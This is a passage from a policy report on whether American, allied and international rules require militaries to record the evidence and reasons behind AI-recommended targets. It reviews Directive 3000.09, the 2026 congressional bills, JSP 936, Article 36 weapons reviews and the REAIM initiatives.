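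Staff can make disclosure easier by writing the reasons separately from the sources. "Two independent reports, the newer 14 hours old, place a Taliban commander in the building" gives a court the number and age of the reports without identifying an informant. That level of detail might have helped the state in the Chora case, where the judges noted that the state had not argued that secrecy kept it from being more specific.

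A good record is of little use if nobody will act on it. The Hawija emails became public because the New York Times obtained 5,400 pages of American civilian casualty reviews under freedom of information law. When a member of Congress asked in 2022 whether the Pentagon would revisit such cases, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin replied that it had no intention "to re-litigate cases".

### Objections to keeping full records

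Software can save most of the items in the table automatically, leaving staff to supply mainly reasons, dissent and rejected options. This should reduce any delay to operations, which commanders may object to. If dictating these items takes two minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, compared with 500 hours for half-hour reviews. In an urgent strike, staff could record the radio traffic and add their reasons afterwards, marked with the time. The Chora judges accepted that the task force had faced extreme danger but still wanted as precise an explanation as possible, partly because the fighting had subsided hours before the bombing.

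The risk to intelligence is more serious. A full record puts sources, thresholds and known weaknesses in one place, and an enemy who stole it could learn how to avoid detection. A force can reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive reports with the agency that collected them and storing only a reference in the strike file. This works only if the agency keeps the report and can find it, which the Dutch ministry failed to do with its own footage. In 2023, Dutch government auditors examining records from Afghanistan found that some original storage devices were kept in safes without a backup and could become unreadable with age.

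Records can also encourage defensive form-filling. After Hawija, the Dutch detachment commander suspected that civilians had died but left this out of his official report, saying he had no visible proof. The ministry did not alert prosecutors until eight months after the strike. A separate field for suspicions and doubts, with no proof required, might have revealed his suspicion sooner. The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" The answer would often be worth recording. Inspectors can look for empty reasons. If 200 approvals from one shift all give the reason "valid military objective, proportionate", the staff were probably just completing a form.

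People are more likely to record their reasons honestly if they can be punished for omitting or falsifying a reason but not for admitting a doubt. That protection can't be complete, because a commander who records a serious doubt and strikes anyway has created evidence of recklessness, so some commanders will keep their doubts to themselves.

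## What have governments required, and do the rules cover target recommendations?

Governments have published many principles and rules for military AI since 2020. None of the main ones clearly requires a force to keep a record of the reasons for choosing a target and an effect when software only recommends them. Most cover weapons that select targets by themselves, or how engineers build and test a system.

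Ordinary targeting doctrine comes closer, because it calls for American and NATO staffs to keep target folders. But commanders may depart from American doctrine in exceptional circumstances, and the American target folder has no heading for rejected options. A general American statute also requires federal agencies to document their decisions, but it does not specify what the record of a strike must contain.

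### American rules now in force

The best-known American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may find possible targets and rank them for an operator but engage only those the operator has selected.

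The directive applies only to weapons. It covers an image detector built into an armed drone, but probably not the same detector in planning software at headquarters, where it can propose hundreds of targets a day.

Even where the directive applies, its main phrase "has lacked a clear definition", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) adds in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition either. An officer who approves a target after 50 seconds has exercised some human judgment, but the directive gives no test for whether that judgment was enough.

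The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader because they apply to all of its AI, including software that only recommends. One of the five principles is that AI should be "traceable", which means that relevant personnel should understand the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. In the warehouse example, this would help an auditor find out which images had trained the detector, but it wouldn't require the commander to record why the warehouse was worth destroying that morning.

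Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about speed. It calls for the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It also sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. A safeguard that Congress wrote into law would be harder to remove than the directive and the ethical principles, which are department policy.

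### What happens when the Pentagon buys targeting software

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software turn its AI principles into required steps. They invented a program called Targeting AI, partly modelled on Project Maven, that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning phase of the department's main process for buying software. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

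For each of five concerns, they asked whether the rules specified what a program office should write, decide or review. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it did, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office might overlook |
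| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum standards for recording where training data came from and how people labelled it |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates after delivery | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required oversight plan, or a review that checks for one |

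The department has plenty of guidance on human oversight, but its purchasing process has no set point at which someone must confirm that a program follows that guidance. A program could therefore move from planning into development without documented limits on its use or a technical means for people to override it.

Because of the gap in traceability, a program office investigating a wrong target recommendation might be unable to tell whether the cause was bad training data, tampering with the model or a flaw in the surrounding code. Lugo and Davis also warn that an office may treat a major change to a model as a routine update. That risk grows if the department replaces its models every few months.

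The same rules generally worked for the flight planner because a person can check its route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. This suggests that the problem is specific to AI and not just a result of vague Pentagon purchasing rules.

The study is limited because one person assigned all the ratings, the program was invented, and the analysis covers only planning documents. It can't show what Maven's own managers did, and a careful office could write an oversight plan without being told to. On the other hand, the "partial" rating for updates may be too generous. It relies partly on a White House memorandum on buying AI that excludes national security systems, and a real targeting program would almost certainly be such a system.

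Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI track to the existing software purchasing process and requiring certain content in the planning documents. That would make it easier to establish which version of a model recommended a target. The approver's reasons would still need a separate rule.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that they didn't clearly understand how the military was using AI there. *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes the chairman, Mike Rogers, on whether a person always approved the strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, adding that he already had a lot to do. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Another member, Rob Wittman, was confident that a human always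 made the decision, which may be true but doesn't show what that person knew.

Members of both parties then proposed rules, several of them for the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets military policy.

The House committee's version deals most directly with recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09. New guidelines would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for target development (choosing targets) and weaponeering (choosing the means of attack). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called it a "big change". He pointed out that the conventional process has built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise.

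But the Pentagon would write the guidelines, and the provision as reported doesn't require them to include a record of reasons. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but worries that restrictions will stay in place after the software has improved. That objection applies less to a duty to keep records than to a limit on use, because better software should make records easier to produce.

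The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic" and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and gives the testing work to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds.

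Much of this language comes from two bills. Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) summarises one of them, written by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill sorts military AI into two tiers of risk and requires that operators be able to monitor any deployed system, notice unintended behaviour and switch it off. An off switch is useful for a drone attacking the wrong vehicle, but much less useful for planning software, because a building the software has wrongly recommended stays on the target list after shutdown.

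Senator Mark Kelly introduced the other bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require systems to keep "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an attack. This duty probably covers target recommendations, because it applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. However, the bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", and several of its requirements refer only to "the weapon system".

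Kelly's list would preserve most of the event log and part of the provenance for a strike, but it leaves out the rationale. "Decision logic" seems to mean the software's logic, since the bill uses the phrase alongside "weapon system status". A record of "human operator actions" would show that the commander pressed "approve", but not why. The bill also doesn't mention rejected options or the reasons for choosing an effect. All its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

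Some of its other provisions address losses described earlier. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets manually, which should help preserve their skills. They could report doubts about a system "without fear of reprisal". The repository would include cases where software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target, so staff could learn from mistakes that reviewers had caught.

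In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate House bill with a simpler safeguard. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

This requirement for a second source that isn't AI would require an independent check if that source were current and separate from the first. But a database entry made by a person would also qualify. At Minab, a commander could have compared Maven's recommendation with the official database entry, found that they agreed, and met the literal requirement. The age and origin of the second source matter more than whether software produced it.

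### The reporting amendment and the September hearing

Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona proposed a report on what had already happened. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 15 June, would give the defense secretary 60 days after the bill became law to report on the use of AI in strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June. The report would have to:

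- describe how the military used AI in the sequence leading to strikes
- assess how effective, accurate and reliable the tools were
- evaluate any technical errors and their consequences
- determine whether any system made tactical decisions, such as selecting a target, without human oversight or confirmation

The main report would be unclassified, with an optional secret annex, so the public might learn more than it has from anonymous officials. But the Pentagon could answer the last two items truthfully and still reveal little about a case like Minab. Software that correctly processes an outdated label has arguably made no technical error, and if an officer confirmed the target, the software didn't act alone. The amendment wouldn't require the Pentagon to report what evidence approvers saw or what reasons they recorded.

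Oliverio reported on a hearing of 16 September where witnesses doubted that human approval is enough. It was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't send bills to the floor. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so members could hear criticism of the system but not question the people who run it.

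None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put safeguards into the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text of the whole measure dated 8 December, is still a bill.

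A provision that a committee has approved can still be dropped in negotiations between the two chambers. Ansari's amendment is even less certain, because a member can file an amendment without the House voting on it, and the filed text doesn't show whether the House adopted this one. If it becomes law, the report would not be due before February 2027.

### NATO, Britain and other states

NATO's 2021 principles for using AI include "explainability and traceability" and cover any military application, not just weapons. Each member carries out these commitments in its own way. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so the principles now apply to a system much like the American one. NATO's targeting doctrine is still more useful to an investigator because it calls for formal records of decisions and the advice behind them.

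Britain has gone further than most governments. Its Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive applies to AI throughout British defence, so it covers targeting aids whether or not they count as weapons. It makes named senior people responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess ethical risks. One of the principles behind it requires the relevant people to understand a system's outputs and designers to build in ways to help them.

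A British officer could therefore cite the ministry's own policy when objecting to a targeting system that shows only a score. But the documents that *JSP 936* requires mostly describe the system, including its data, testing and risks. They would not record why a commander chose a smaller bomb on a particular night. *JSP 936* is also an internal policy, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament.

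India published a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in 2024, and Japan issued guidelines for developing defence equipment that uses AI in 2025. Both are mainly about whether a system is fit for use. They could improve recommendations, but they don't specify what staff must record about each one.

China has published mainly diplomatic positions rather than operating rules. In a 2021 paper for UN weapons talks, it called for human control over weapon systems and urged states to be cautious about military AI. China's armed forces may have detailed internal rules on target files, but outsiders can't check, and the public papers contain little about evidence or records.

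The European Union's AI Act shows that lawmakers can require AI systems to keep records. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, software that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to log events automatically so that people can trace how it operated. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the legal duty to log a recommended target may be less clear in Europe than the duty to log a rejected job application.

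### Do weapons reviews cover the software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Whether targeting software needs such a review depends on how a state reads those words. On a narrow reading, a weapon is something that injures people or damages property, which a ranked list of targets does not do. A broader reading treats software as part of the means or method of warfare if it shapes whom a force attacks and how. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems on similar grounds. The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, since the choice of targets can affect civilians more than the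 choice between two similar bombs. But states have not agreed on it, and most publish little or nothing about their reviews.

A review could still miss the problem, because lawyers would ask whether the software can be used lawfully, and the answer for a program that suggests targets to a human will nearly always be yes. Much depends on the conditions they attach to their approval. They could require the software to display the date of each source, save its outputs and leave staff enough time to check them, but Article 36 does not oblige them to do so.

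The timing of legal reviews is another weakness. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts from the familiar point that battlefield technology is changing faster than armed forces can. A rifle stays much the same after its review, but a targeting system may get a new language model, a new source of data and a lower threshold within a year, so lawyers who reviewed the original version can't be sure their conclusions still hold. Kelly's bill would require retesting after a significant software update, but only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision.

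### International commitments

Most international work on military AI has focused on autonomous weapons. More recent initiatives include decision-support systems, but they are not binding.

| Initiative | Is it binding? | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No, unless they lead to a treaty that states join | Generally not |
| Political declaration led by the United States, 2023 | No | Yes |
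| REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026 | No | Yes |
| REAIM's expert commission, 2025 | No | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Red Cross recommendations | No | Yes |

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Governments have been working on elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Their draft describes weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Even a binding treaty based on that description would not cover a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike.

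The 2023 American declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed, expressly covers decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they will make their methods and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel and train users to guard against automation bias. Like the "traceable" principle, these commitments concern understanding the system more than recording each decision.

The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. The document from the 2024 summit in Seoul comes closest to addressing target recommendations, because it says that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what military AI produces. This is weaker than requiring personnel to do so and to keep a record of the result.

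Support has also weakened. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign. In September 2025, REAIM's expert commission published a report recommending that states build responsibility into military AI from design through use, but its recommendations are not binding.

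In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. Such resolutions don't oblige armies to keep files, though they can show what most states think and may help a customary rule develop.

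The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. For decision support software, it concentrates on how forces can use the software within existing law, for instance by cross-checking its outputs. This is the most practical advice of the group, and a force that followed it would have better reasons to record for selecting a target, but the advice creates no new rule that forces must follow.

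### Is existing law enough?

Some governments argue that they don't need new rules. The duties to verify a target, take precautions and avoid excessive harm apply whatever tools a force uses. Commanders already answer for their orders, and can be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. A detailed rule about software could be out of date within two years, and could discourage a force from adopting a tool that would have detected a school.

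This is a good argument against new rules on whom a force may attack. Existing law protected the Minab school, and a treaty that mentioned AI would not have added to that protection.

The argument is much weaker for evidence and records. The treaty rules on attacks require people to verify a target, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough, how old it may be, or what staff must write down afterwards. States must also investigate possible war crimes, but that duty doesn't specify what a force must save beforehand.

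Command responsibility doesn't fill that gap, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. If each person in the chain made an honest mistake based on the same database entry, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

Missing records usually help the defence in a criminal trial, because prosecutors must prove guilt. The Dutch state lost the Chora case because of poor records, but that was a civil claim in one country. An army that expects to face only criminal trials, or no court at all, has a legal reason to write down less.

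A government could require better records without changing the law on targets. It would still have to decide how detailed the records should be and who outside the chain of command could read them. An ally might refuse to share intelligence that could end up in them. These problems are reasons to draft a rule carefully, but they aren't evidence that existing law already contains one.
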